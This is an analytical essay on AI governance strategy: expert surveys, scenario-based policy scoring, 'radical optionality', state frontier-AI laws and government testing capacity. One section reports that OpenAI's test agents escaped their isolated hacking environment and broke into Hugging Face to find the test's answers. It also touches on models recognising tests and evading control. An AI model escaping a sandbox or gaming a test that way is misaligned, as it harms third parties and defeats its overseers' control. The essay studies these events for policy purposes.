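Readers can see how a single author's ranking follows from its assumptions, which they can't see from an average of 107 answers. For example, Dickens assumes that animal welfare matters and that misaligned AI could cause human extinction. A reader who rejects the first assumption can drop two of the four recommendations and keep the rest. But Dickens had no background in policy, spent only an hour on some topics that could have filled a doctoral thesis, and chose the two areas to focus on before comparing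 projects within them. Dickens also admits not understanding why some respected colleagues think advocacy backfires by default. A survey could at least have measured how common that view is, and respondents could have given their reasons in a follow-up question.

### Why agreement can mislead

These surveys can seem to agree more than they do, because a high score means something different in each.

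| Survey | Who answered | What they rated | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | 107 AI governance specialists | 53 intermediate goals | The respondent would welcome funding for it |
| Schuett and colleagues | 51 experts on AI safety and governance | 50 laboratory practices | Laboratories should do it |
| Uuk and colleagues | 76 experts on AI and its risks | 27 safety measures | It would reduce a particular risk if done well |
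| Informal trade-off poll | 50 readers of one blog | People, projects and policy improvements | It is worth many alignment researchers |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 53 researchers | 105 technical research areas | Solving it would prevent severe harm, or $10 million would bring progress |
| Ojanen and colleagues | 29 European experts | EU policies and possible futures | It is important, desirable or likely, depending on the question |
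| Gekker and colleagues | 14 security and policy experts, plus 7 on effort | 68 security projects | It is important, or important for the effort it takes |
| Saeri and colleagues | 272 AI experts | 24 risks | The risk is severe |

Rethink Priorities' question about funding suited its purpose, since Open Philanthropy had commissioned the survey. But a person might think protecting model weights is essential and still oppose a grant for it, because AI companies can pay for it themselves. Another might welcome a grant for a less important goal that nobody else funds. Answers about funding therefore don't reliably show what reaching a goal would achieve, which is what somebody choosing a career or drafting a law needs to know.

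The respondents also tend to know each other and read the same things. Of the 33 people who agreed to be named as participants in GovAI's survey, 11 worked at Google DeepMind and three, including Muehlhauser, were staff or advisers of Open Philanthropy. Noemi Dreksler worked on both GovAI's survey and the later one by Uuk and colleagues, which based its list of measures partly on GovAI's. Outside audits did very well in both surveys, but because of this overlap, the second result isn't fully independent confirmation of the first.

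Averaging many answers improves accuracy less when respondents tend to make the same errors. If everyone's errors are equally large on average, and the correlation between any two people's errors is r, the average of n answers is only as accurate as the average of n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent answers. With 107 respondents and a correlation of 0.2, that is 107 ÷ 22.2, or about five. Adding a thousand more people from the same network would hardly help, because the figure can never rise above 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5. Nobody has measured the correlation among AI strategists, so 0.2 is only an illustration, but it suggests that a few respondents who learned about AI outside that network could improve the average more than another hundred from within it.

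### Working backwards from the end

Some critics object to polling itself. One argues that people should find intermediate goals by working backwards from the final aim, such as surviving the arrival of very powerful AI. They would identify the main barriers, gather information about the options and try hard to find faults in each idea. This approach is meant to uncover valuable goals and obstacles that nobody has thought of yet, whereas a survey mostly collects opinions about ideas already on the list.

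An average rating of 4.2 for "monitor data centres" doesn't show the reasoning behind it, so a critic can't identify which step is wrong. A critic can do this when the goal is derived step by step from a larger aim. For example, to ensure that no company secretly trains a dangerous model, somebody has to be able to detect large training runs, which requires knowing where the chips are and having some way to check what they are doing. A critic could object that developers may learn to train dangerous models on too few chips for anyone to notice.

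Dickens applies a similar test to legislation, looking for proposals where one can trace how passing the law would lead to humanity's survival. Dickens doesn't know of any set of policies that meets this demanding standard.

The goals that people reach by working backwards depend on the plan they start from. Someone who starts from a halt will derive different goals from someone who starts from a coalition lead, so people who disagree about plans will also disagree about goals. A long chain of reasoning is also likely to contain a mistake. If each of six steps has an independent 80 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all six are right is only about 26 per cent (0.8⁶). A person working alone may not notice the mistaken step.

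Polls are better at finding disagreement, and they can turn up new ideas if they invite suggestions. Respondents to GovAI's survey suggested 50 more practices, as many as the original list contained, and respondents to O'Brien and colleagues' survey proposed 16 more research directions. The critic also grants that surveys can create common knowledge, meaning that people learn what others think and know that the others have learned it too. This is useful to a funder about to back a goal that a quarter of the field considers harmful, but only if the organisers publish the share of negative ratings as well as the average.

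The two methods work best in sequence. Strategists could first work backwards from each plan and write down the reasoning behind every goal. They could then ask people with different backgrounds which steps in it they doubt, and what reaching the goal would do under other plans. None of the surveys above asked respondents to rate the same goal separately under a halt, a coalition lead and a balance.

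## Scoring goals against several strategies and futures

Two think tanks have made roughly this comparison, though they relied on their own staff. Delaney and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) asked how desirable various policy objectives would be under nine high-level plans. For *AI Preparedness*, seven staff members of the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, scored more than forty policy options for Europe and tested them against five possible futures.

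### Objectives under nine visions

IAPS calls its nine plans strategic visions. They differ in the role governments play, how centralised AI development is, and how the major powers treat each other. BlueDot's *Visions of Victory*, a course unit that assigns the IAPS report, describes a map with one axis from private to government control and another from centralised to distributed development. A national project run by the US government would be near the government and centralised ends, and many companies competing under light rules would be near the opposite ends. A long halt to frontier AI development is harder to place, because the axes describe who develops it and a halt would stop everyone.

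Each vision gets four ratings, shown as colours from red to green. Three cover the dangers of takeover, war and a seizure of power, and the fourth covers feasibility. Delaney and colleagues call the ratings subjective. Rating feasibility separately makes sense because a vision could avoid all three dangers and still have almost no chance of happening. But anyone looking for robust objectives must then decide how much an unlikely vision should count, since it hardly matters if an objective fails only under a vision that nobody could carry out.

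Delaney and colleagues found that some objectives, such as better cybersecurity at AI developers, are desirable under almost every vision. This is probably because security protects whatever arrangement a vision sets up. A national project loses its advantage if spies copy the model. A halt is hard to enforce if stolen weights are running on computers that inspectors don't know about. If several leading companies agree to shared rules, they have little reason to follow them when an outsider can steal their results and ignore the rules. Security probably matters least to people who want developers to publish their weights anyway.

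A larger American lead over China is different because its desirability is itself in dispute. Delaney and colleagues judged it less valuable under visions that try to preserve an international balance of power.

The IAPS report also looks for the cruxes that divide the visions, including how fast AI will progress and how much it will change relations between countries. In the report's account, a person's views on the cruxes point to a vision, which in turn points to policy objectives. For example, somebody who expects AI to decide which country dominates the century has more reason to favour a national project than somebody who expects it to matter about as much as earlier technologies did. People who disagree about the cruxes or visions can still agree on cybersecurity, but they have to resolve more of their disagreement before they can agree on the American lead.

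The institute's own policy work is less neutral. Its *Priorities for Frontier AI Policy* calls for measures to advance American leadership in AI, and IAPS has proposed tighter controls on chip exports and a US–China dialogue about AI incidents. This doesn't contradict the earlier ratings, since an organisation can map nine visions fairly and still prefer some of them, and "leadership" may mean something short of a widening lead. But a funder who wants only robust objectives can't assume that everything IAPS recommends is one.

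RAND's *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* takes a similar approach for the United States alone. It sets out six typical strategies and several "no-regret steps". Policy writers generally use that phrase for steps worth taking whatever happens, which is a much weaker claim than literally zero regret under every strategy.

### Options for Europe under five futures

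The Centre for Future Generations had developed its five futures in an earlier study, which arranged them by how fast AI improves and how concentrated its development becomes:

- **Plateau:** AI keeps improving but with diminishing returns, open-weight models spread, and Europe catches up.
- **Big AI:** progress continues at its present pace, and a few companies become almost impossible to challenge.
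- **Arms Race:** the United States and China compete over AI, safety comes second, and Europe is under pressure to pick a side.
- **Diplomacy:** a serious incident, or strong evidence of catastrophic risk, leads governments to negotiate safety standards, inspections and perhaps a pause.
- **Takeoff:** AI systems fully automate AI research, so each generation speeds up the next.

The staff then compiled a longlist of policy options, many of them from that study or from proposals in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. To stay on the list, an option had to help Europe in several futures, be concrete enough for an identifiable body to carry out, and fit with the others as a package.

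Seven evaluators, working independently, scored each option from 1 to 3 on urgency, political tractability (how favourable the politics are) and difficulty of implementation. For robustness, they noted the futures in which an option would be especially valuable and any in which it could backfire, rather than giving a score. They also stated how confident they were in recommending each option and voted for their ten favourites. CFG kept twenty options that did well across the futures, giving extra weight to those with both high confidence and many votes.

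CFG flagged an option as potentially controversial if at least three of the seven evaluators saw a significant downside in particular futures, or thought its value depended heavily on which future occurred. Flagged options stayed on the list. *AI Preparedness* doesn't identify them, though they would be the most useful ones for a reader to examine.

Six of the twenty options received the top rating for urgency, and the other fourteen received the middle rating. The table shows how much the evaluators said those six would matter in each future, and includes verification tools for comparison.

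| Option | Plateau | Big AI | Arms Race | Diplomacy | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unify EU capital markets | Valuable, less urgent | Critical | Critical | Important | Essential |
| Hire AI experts into government | Valuable | Important | Essential | Vital | Essential |
| Create special compute zones | Valuable | Essential | Critical | Important | Critical |
| Use AI to defend critical infrastructure from hackers | Valuable | Essential | Critical | Important | Critical |
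| Make models harder to misuse | Critical | Less urgent | Essential | Helps cooperation | Highly valuable |
| Fund basic AI safety science | Valuable | Important | Critical | Highly valuable | Essential |
| Build verification tools (not among the six) | Less in demand | Moderate | Essential | Essential | Important |

The six differ more in how hard they would be to achieve. Unifying capital markets would let money for AI companies move freely between EU countries, but it has the worst possible ratings for both tractability and difficulty. Safety science has the best possible ratings for both. It fits CFG's definition of a "quick win", as does AI-powered cyber defence.

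The case for governments hiring AI experts is strong in every scenario. In Takeoff or an Arms Race, governments would have to judge dangers quickly and act. In Diplomacy, they would need experts to design inspections and negotiate over them, and in Big AI, to regulate a few dominant companies. Even in a Plateau, they would need experts to manage how people use AI, although the stakes would be lower. The Centre for Future Generations also treats hiring as a condition for all its other recommendations, since none can work well without technical staff. The evaluators gave hiring a middling score for tractability and rated it hard to implement. Governments would have to pay salaries close to those in industry and bypass recruitment procedures that take months.

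Verification tools score less consistently across strategies and futures. They include hardware that shows where chips are running and what they are being used for, and tamper-evident logs of how a company trained its model. CFG argues that neither the United States nor China would trust the other's checks, so Europe could supply the equipment and act as a broker.

The evaluators rated such tools essential in an Arms Race, but they also wrote that success depends on both powers agreeing to take part, which is least likely in that future. The rating makes more sense if the Arms Race ends with a near-miss that frightens the powers, and neutral countries set up monitoring. The rating measures how useful the tools would be if rivals accepted them, so funders also need to know how likely rivals are to accept them.

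The options' ratings in the table also tend to rise and fall together across futures. All seven options are critical or essential in an Arms Race, and six of the seven matter least in a Plateau. The futures differ largely in how much is at stake rather than in which policy is best. That supports preparing early, but it doesn't help much with choosing what to prepare.

Work on making models harder to misuse is the exception. It is critical in a Plateau, where open-weight models are everywhere, and less urgent in Big AI, where restrictions already limit access to them. A forecast of how widely open-weight models will spread would therefore change how much priority this work should get.

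### Special compute zones

IAPS considered several plans, while CFG considered several futures in which any plan would have to work. Their aims also differed. Delaney and colleagues looked for ways to reduce dangers to everyone, whereas CFG's first condition for keeping an option was that it strengthened Europe's position. An option can easily meet one of these aims and not the other, as special compute zones show.

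Europe has only about 5 per cent of the world's AI compute. Negele and colleagues have examined what Europe could lose from its weak position in AI. The European Commission has proposed a law that aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, according to Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*. Permits can take more than four years, but in a special compute zone a developer would need approval from only one office, on a site chosen in advance. CFG suggests using old coal plants as sites because they already have strong connections to the electricity grid.

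The case for the zones is strong in Europe. The evaluators considered them critical in two futures, essential in one and at least valuable in the others. Governments would not have to spend much, because private companies would pay for most of the data centres. Those companies would build only if they expected customers, so if demand never came, the main loss would be the effort of preparing the sites.

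Whether the zones help the world as a whole depends on the plan. Under a halt, every new data centre is another site to monitor, and more compute could let more organisations do dangerous training runs. Under a coalition lead, the zones help if Europe belongs to the coalition. Under a balance among many actors, they could reduce dependence on American companies, but they could also add another competitor to a race.

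Part of the benefit to Europe is also relative. If Europe tripled its AI compute and nobody else built any, the world's total would rise by 10 per cent and Europe's share would go from 5 to about 14 per cent. If everybody tripled their compute, Europe's share would stay at 5 per cent and the world's total would triple. European companies might still gain from having data centres nearby, but Europe would have no more bargaining power than before, and a halt would be harder to enforce.

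This doesn't make the zones a serious danger. The EU's planned "AI Gigafactories" would contain about 500,000 advanced chips in total, while OpenAI alone expected to own over a million by the end of 2025. Large sites with public permits are also much easier to inspect than hidden ones. But CFG could not have detected even a large harm to the world with its method. In the Diplomacy future, the evaluators gave the zones credit for hosting verification equipment, but their published note doesn't mention that negotiators arranging a pause would have more compute to account for.

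A test based only on global risk can mislead too, because it may favour an objective that no government has much reason to pursue. The best candidates would pass both tests, and security seems to do so. One of CFG's twenty options is data centres secure enough to protect model weights from theft, and the evaluators rated it essential in an Arms Race and in Takeoff. IAPS and CFG had different aims and methods, so their agreement on security is better evidence than either rating alone.

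A fuller exercise would vary strategies and futures together. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* does this on a small scale by comparing three strategies, and also considers how the world might move from one to another. Nine visions and five futures would give 45 combinations, so each evaluator scoring forty goals would have to make 1,800 judgements. A realistic version would need fewer visions, futures and goals.

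### Selection, colleagues and missing interactions

Both think tanks relied on a few colleagues. Colleagues can discuss options in detail and apply a rubric consistently, but their errors are likely to be correlated. If that correlation were 0.5, CFG's seven evaluators would provide about as much information as 1.75 independent ones.

*AI Preparedness*, by Janků, Bogerd and four colleagues, also chose among ideas that their organisation, CFG, already liked. Three of the six had co-written *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, one of the longlist's two main sources. The final twenty include a "CERN for AI", a publicly governed research institution for which CFG had already published a blueprint. It may still be a good idea, but its place on the list adds little to what CFG had already argued.

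The rule for flagging controversy would also miss a lot of it. Suppose 30 per cent of all experts would see a serious downside to an option. Even if the seven evaluators were a random sample of experts, the chance that three or more of them would see it is only about 35 per cent, so the option would usually not be flagged. Colleagues who think alike could also overlook a downside that outsiders would notice at once.

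CFG also chose the twenty options for their robustness, so it is unsurprising that they look robust. It used the same five futures to find options and to test them. A stricter test would use a future that CFG did not use in its search, such as one in which investment in AI collapses and leaves data centres empty.

Chance will also have helped some options. If half the variation in scores across the longlist came from random error, the winners would on average be only half as far above the longlist's mean as their scores suggest. None of the published notes on the twenty options describes a future in which an option would do harm, although the evaluators looked for such cases. Options that would be extremely valuable in one future and useless in the others mostly dropped out, but a government might still want some of them ready in case that future arrives.

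The Centre for Future Generations describes its scores as indicative rather than precise, and its priorities shift within the report. The opening list of six urgent actions includes hiring experts and making models harder to misuse. The conclusion's discussion of measures that cannot wait replaces these two with semiconductor policy and simpler digital regulation, even though each had only the middle rating for urgency.

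The largest gap is that CFG scored the options one at a time but says they work only as a system. It warns governments against "cherry-picking" and argues that partial implementation may not bring even partial results, but acknowledges that its method doesn't capture how the options affect each other.

CFG wants Europe to be able to threaten to withhold technology that chipmakers need, and gives this option middling scores for tractability and difficulty. But it also says the threat won't be credible while other countries can retaliate by cutting off energy or raw materials. Reducing those dependencies is a separate option, with the worst scores for both. If the first option depends on the second, it is much harder than its own scores indicate.

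A simpler proposal, for a common AI governance standard modelled on the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, puts more emphasis on such links. It collects the measures recommended in about 50 overviews of AI safety and groups them by purpose. Six experts were asked to review the result. The proposal has three goals: to create safe AI, to ensure that AI already in use is safe, and to help society withstand disruption. Under these are nine subgoals, including regulatory visibility, protection from malicious actors and a catch-all group for measures that serve several purposes. Arrows show where success with one group of measures affects another, though a detailed map of these dependencies is still to come.

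Governments could use such a standard as a checklist to find gaps in their laws. But the standard doesn't score its subgoals against different plans or futures. Measures were included because experts often recommend them, so the standard has the same weakness as an opinion survey. One of the nine subgoals is to increase government control of AI, which could mean giving governments the power to shut down frontier development or launching a national project to win the race.

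## The case for building the ability to act before choosing how to act

Governments don't have to choose yet between shutting down frontier AI and racing to build it. They could first develop the ability to respond well, then decide when they know more. Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, call this strategy "radical optionality". Governments would avoid strict rules for now but hire experts, collect information and pass laws that are easy to adapt.

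The argument has four premises:

1. There is a real possibility that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, will arrive within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what harm they will cause or how best to govern them.
3. A technology with major military uses will need some government oversight sooner or later.
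4. Institutions that can provide good oversight take years to build.

Winter and Bullock leave the first premise for others to defend. In a later summary, Bullock (2026) extends the window to about 15 years and asks readers to accept only a small chance. Winter and Bullock support the second premise with governments' poor record of predicting technology. For example, Congress passed a law on home taping in 1992 that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost at once. They support the third by comparing AI to nuclear weapons, which hardly anyone thinks should be sold openly. They base the fourth on the time it takes to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and design lawful powers.

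If nobody knows which rules will be needed, it makes sense to delay the detailed ones. But if some rules will eventually be needed, and their writers need years of preparation, that preparation has to start now. The benefit of this approach is its option value, which is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

An invented example shows what that value depends on. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that AI is dangerous enough to need strict rules. Compared with doing nothing, strict rules do 10 units of good if AI is dangerous and 6 units of harm if it isn't, because they hold back useful products. Imposing them today does an expected 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 2 units of good. A government that spends 1 unit on preparation, and imposes the rules only if the danger appears, can expect 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 units.

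This assumes that the government always acts in time and never acts without need. Let q be the chance that it acts in time if AI is dangerous, and h the chance that it imposes strict rules if AI isn't dangerous. Waiting is then worth 5q − 3h − 1. Even if h is zero, waiting beats strict rules today only if q is above 60 per cent. If the chance of danger is 80 per cent instead of 50, q has to be above 97.5 per cent. Someone who thinks the danger is likely can therefore accept all four premises and still want strict rules now. Winter and Bullock reply that such a person should support their measures anyway, because these can pass and stricter ones can't, at least in the short term.

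### How much to spend

Winter and Bullock also want governments to spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on this. They argue that, given what is at stake, a measure with a 95 per cent chance of wasting the money and a 5 per cent chance of some benefit would justify its cost a thousand times over.

The four premises don't support this, because none of them shows how much a measure would help. Suppose a $1 billion programme has a 5 per cent chance of lowering the probability of a catastrophe by one in a thousand. The programme is worth the money if avoiding the catastrophe is worth more than $20 trillion, and most people would accept that it is. If the programme would lower the probability by only one in a million, the figure rises to $20 quadrillion.

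Governments are limited by more than money. There are few suitable experts, and a senator who uses up favours on one AI bill has fewer left for the next, so governments would still have to rank measures that are all worth their cost. Winter and Bullock do exclude measures likely to do more harm than good, but those are hard to identify because of Muehlhauser's sign uncertainty, which is uncertainty about whether a measure helps or harms. The weaker claim that governments should spend far more than they do is much easier to defend.

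### What each measure keeps open

Most of the measures give governments better information. Transparency rules make companies publish facts about their models, so that academics and rivals can check them. Reporting rules make companies give information to a government agency in confidence, which allows more detail without exposing trade secrets. Both preserve the option to write well-aimed rules later. The Biden administration proposed a federal reporting rule that, by Winter and Bullock's estimate, would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. The government abandoned the proposal after President Trump revoked the executive order on AI.

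Audits would check whether a company's safety plan is adequate and whether the company follows it. They would make it safer for a government to let companies choose their own methods, because outsiders could tell if those methods failed.

Whistleblower protections help people report dangers that a company would rather keep quiet. California's 2025 transparency law, SB 53, protects only certain employees, such as those responsible for managing catastrophic risks. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traces this narrow coverage to late amendments. A federal bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger even if nobody has broken a law, which matters because releasing a dangerous model is often legal.

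Information sharing preserves the option of a coordinated response to an emergency, which agencies can't easily arrange on short notice. Some of this sharing requires less regulation, because competition law can discourage laboratories from exchanging safety findings. Governments could state which exchanges are allowed.

Conditional rules take effect only if a specified event occurs. For example, a law could require stronger protection for any model that passes a certain test of hacking ability. Companies would pay little until then, and legislators wouldn't have to start drafting in a crisis. But these rules depend on good reporting and testing, because somebody has to notice when a model meets the condition.

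Winter and Bullock also oppose broad federal bans on state AI laws. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove such a ban, originally set to last ten years, from a budget bill. If the ban had become law, Congress might never have replaced or repealed it, since it passed only 27 laws in 2023.

### SB 1047 and the $100 million threshold

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have made frontier developers assess whether their models could cause mass death, pay for annual outside audits and maintain a "kill switch". According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), it would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations at a cost of more than $100 million.

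Winter and Bullock think the cost threshold would have been more or less obsolete within months. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, one of the best reasoning models of its time. DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the model R1 was built on. That figure excludes earlier experiments and the further training that produced R1, but even ten times as much would have been below the threshold.

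Changing the number would have taken a new bill and many months, if the legislature had managed it at all. A regulator could have done it much faster. But Winter and Bullock suspect that legislators, who had left more to a regulator in earlier versions, added the cost threshold to assure startups that the law would not apply to them. A regulator who can lower a threshold quickly can't offer the same assurance. Winter and Bullock accept this drawback, provided that the legislature limits the regulator's authority and supervises its use.

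Legislators have since mostly ignored the advice. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology may only advise them on whom the law should cover, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. New York's RAISE Act also fixes its thresholds in the statute, at 10²⁶ calculations for a frontier model and $500 million in annual revenue for a large developer. The compute threshold could become obsolete when training gets cheaper, though the revenue threshold won't. The EU, by contrast, gives its regulator, the European AI Office, wide discretion over which models count as posing systemic risk.

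### Where the laws stand

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and frontier developers to report critical incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting. New York opened registration on 10 November 2026, and *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (Chip Dispatch, 2026) lists maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect in 2027.

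The public can't get the incident reports through records requests in California (CalMatters, 2025) or New York (Bot Mutiny, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026), so whether anyone learns from the reports depends on the officials who receive them.

The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can follow to comply with the AI Act, goes further by requiring a detailed safety framework and a separate report showing how each model complies with it. Companies sometimes have to send these to the AI Office. Since August 2026, the AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

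The basic approach has support beyond people who worry about extinction. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for such a fast-changing technology. *Trust but Verify*, by Singer and colleagues (2026), presents SB 53 as a response to an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench bad rules but acting late may leave people exposed. The law is therefore meant to produce evidence for later decisions.

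### A breach that nobody had to report

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then revealed that the agents were its own. It had been testing their hacking abilities in an isolated environment, and they had escaped to look for the test's answers. At a hearing in August, a California official said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

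*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), by Winter and Bullock's colleagues Arnold and Llerena, explains why. The California, New York and Illinois laws define a critical incident identically, with four categories. Three require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A company may need a full investigation to find out whether an incident meets all these conditions. Even then, the report needs little more than a date and a brief summary.

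OpenAI let in outside investigators but restricted them to an 18-day period, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the breach. OpenAI's leaders opposed that bill but now want SB 53 strengthened.

The breach is good evidence that a rule can require too little to inform anyone. In April, Winter and Bullock had called the limited contents of the state laws appropriate, partly because they wanted detailed reports to go to a federal agency, but the federal rule no longer exists. Arnold and Llerena want companies to report serious safety failures before anyone gets hurt, including failures of unreleased models, and want regulators to be able to update the rules and demand details. They would limit the burden by allowing periodic reports for less urgent events. Their proposal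 would still burden companies far less than a ban or a licence, so the breach is stronger evidence against the state laws than against collecting information. But legislators who aim first for the lightest possible burden may receive reports only about disasters that everyone already knows about.

Audits could fill part of the gap. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) reported in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* that Newsom had signed bills on independent audits by mid-September 2026. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes the governor's office describing the standards as the first in the country.

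### When waiting closes options

The first and fourth premises together create a problem for the strategy. If powerful AI may be only a few years away and good institutions take years to build, governments may not be ready in time even if they start now, which means a low q in the invented example. Governor Kathy Hochul announced the first full-time hire for New York's AI office in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*), less than four months before the RAISE Act takes effect. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have sped up state AI policy by about two years.

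Winter and Bullock agree that preparation may stop being enough once transformative AI is imminent and serious dangers are appearing. But they don't specify what evidence should end the wait, and a reader of Bullock's summary called that decision the harder problem. Without an agreed trigger, there may always be a reason to wait another year. Conditional rules would help, because legislators would set the trigger in advance.

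Supporters of a halt can use the same reasoning about lead times, as MIRI does for its "off switch". A government that waits until the danger is obvious may be unable to stop AI development. Winter and Bullock's list contains nothing like an off switch, and they consider a treaty banning frontier development both bad policy and unrealistic. But a government can have the means to stop without committing to use them, so their own argument gives them some reason to want an off switch.

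A kill switch at a single company is a much smaller version of this ability, since it would not stop a rival's models or a stolen copy. California's SB 1047 would have required one, while an early draft of SB 53 would only have made developers disclose whether they could shut their models down. New York's governor said in September 2026 that the state could require one.

### Powers that governments might misuse

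Libertarians worry that officials with new powers will find reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock reply that most of their measures provide information and staff rather than power over companies, and that elected officials should supervise the agencies. That supervision is less reassuring if the elected officials abuse the power themselves. Winter and Bullock take this risk seriously enough to leave wider emergency powers off their list, citing the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic, in which the government appeared to use wartime authorities to punish the company over a contract negotiation. An off switch raises the same concern, because whoever controls it could also decide who may use AI.

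In the invented example, a 20 per cent chance of needless rules lowers the expected value by 0.6 units. If the government also has an 80 per cent chance of acting in time, waiting is worth 2.4 units, only slightly more than imposing strict rules today. Limits on misuse can therefore matter almost as much as speed.

Dean Ball, and separately Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, have proposed that private regulators, rather than governments, do much of the work of overseeing AI. Winter and Bullock reply that both proposals still need a competent government office to license those regulators, and that a group of companies can't force a reckless competitor to follow its standards.

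### Institutional reform and resilience

People who doubt that superintelligence will overwhelm everything else can still want much of this preparation. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they think how fast people and organisations change will limit its effects more than the technology will. For instance, AI may find new drugs quickly while clinical trials still take years. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

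Kapoor and colleagues therefore want to reform institutions, including the ones that approve drugs, rather than just protect them from disruption. They also call societal resilience the most neglected defence and want to make it central. Resilience means that people and essential services can withstand harm and recover from it. A hospital that can treat patients while its computers are down is safer whether the attacker used a frontier model or an old one. Kapoor and colleagues expect capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want safety to depend on controlling every model.

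Winter and Bullock mainly want to prepare the government to make decisions, whereas Kapoor and colleagues also want to prepare everyone affected by the results. The second aim supports the first, because a country that can absorb a serious attack has more time to decide how to respond. Resilience would help much less against a misaligned AI powerful enough to take over, which is what supporters of a halt worry about most.

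## Technical expertise on frontier AI inside government

Winter and Bullock advise waiting to choose a policy, but this works only if someone in government can tell when to stop waiting. New laws require some companies to report on their models, but officials who can't test a model have to take those reports on trust. Building technical expertise in government has broad support, but the goal is too vague to plan for until someone specifies its parts.

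### The parts of technical capacity

Technical capacity means a government's own ability to test, understand and act on frontier AI. It has five parts:

- staff who can design tests and interpret the results
- access to models, ideally before release and with their safeguards switched off
- secure equipment, meaning enough compute and computers isolated well enough to run a dangerous model
- legal power to demand access and to act on what the staff find
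- a route to decision-makers, so that a finding reaches somebody who can respond in time

An agency could have 30 excellent engineers, a secure laboratory and a direct line to the head of government, but no access to models before their release. If its engineers discovered after three weeks of work that a new model could shut down a hospital's network, millions of people would already be using it, and if it were an open-weight model, nobody could take it back. If the agency had early access but no legal power, it would have to stay on good terms with the company, which could stop sharing models after an embarrassing report. If it had everything except a route to decision-makers, the finding might not reach them until after the release.

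A rough calculation shows why the weakest part matters most. Suppose a government can respond in time to a dangerous model only if all five parts work. If four of them each have a 90 per cent chance of working and the fifth has a 20 per cent chance, the chance of a timely response is 0.9⁴ × 0.2, or about 13 per cent. Raising the weakest part's chance to 40 per cent doubles that to about 26 per cent. Making one of the other four certain to work raises it only to about 15 per cent.

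One part can sometimes make up for another. For example, legal power matters less while companies cooperate. But a government that hires engineers because hiring is the easiest part may gain very little from them.

### What each plan would use it for

Inspectors enforcing a halt would have to recognize violations. If a treaty banned models that can do AI research without human help, for example, somebody would have to test whether a given model could. The UK's AI Security Institute already studies this, and lists models' ability to carry out AI research, copy themselves and evade control among its research areas. Governments would need the same skills to decide when they could safely lift the halt.

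A coalition that relies on a lead in AI needs to know how large that lead is. AISI found that the gap in hacking ability between open-weight models and the frontier had narrowed since 2025, when it was six to ten months, but warned that open-weight models might not match the frontier's more recent jumps. Anthropic wants a lead of 12 to 24 months over China, so if some of those open-weight models are Chinese, the coalition may not have the lead in hacking that its plan requires. The lead is also meant to give companies time for safety work, and a government without testers can't tell whether they are using that time well.

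If companies in many countries had models of similar strength, each government would want to check foreign developers' claims about their models. Britain shows that a country can do this without leading in AI development, since much of AISI's best-known work is on American models. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

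All three plans therefore need people who can measure what a model can do, but they differ in what else they need. A halt needs strong legal powers. A coalition could manage with secret findings, while a balance needs findings that rivals will believe, which usually means publishing them.

### How a pre-release test works

The details vary between agencies and between dangers. A test of hacking ability would go roughly like this:

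1. **Access.** The developer gives the testers an unreleased version of the model. The testers often ask for one without safeguards, because they want to know what the model could do if somebody got round them.
2. **The question.** "Is it dangerous?" is too vague to test. "Can it break into a company's network without human help?" is specific enough.
3. **The test itself.** Short puzzles ask the model to exploit a weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Cyber ranges are harder. They are simulated networks, and the model has to break in through a long series of steps. The test should be new, because models can learn the answers to one that has circulated widely.
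4. **The runs.** The model works as an agent, with software tools and a large budget of computation. A small budget could make it fail at something it can really do. Testers repeat the attempt because a model may succeed once and fail the next time.
5. **The checks.** Staff read records of the runs to look for setup errors, cheating and signs that the model had recognised the test. They also compare the result with those of older models.
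6. **The finding.** The testers tell the developer, which may be able to fix some problems before release, and they brief officials. Somebody then decides whether to publish the result, publish part of it or classify it.

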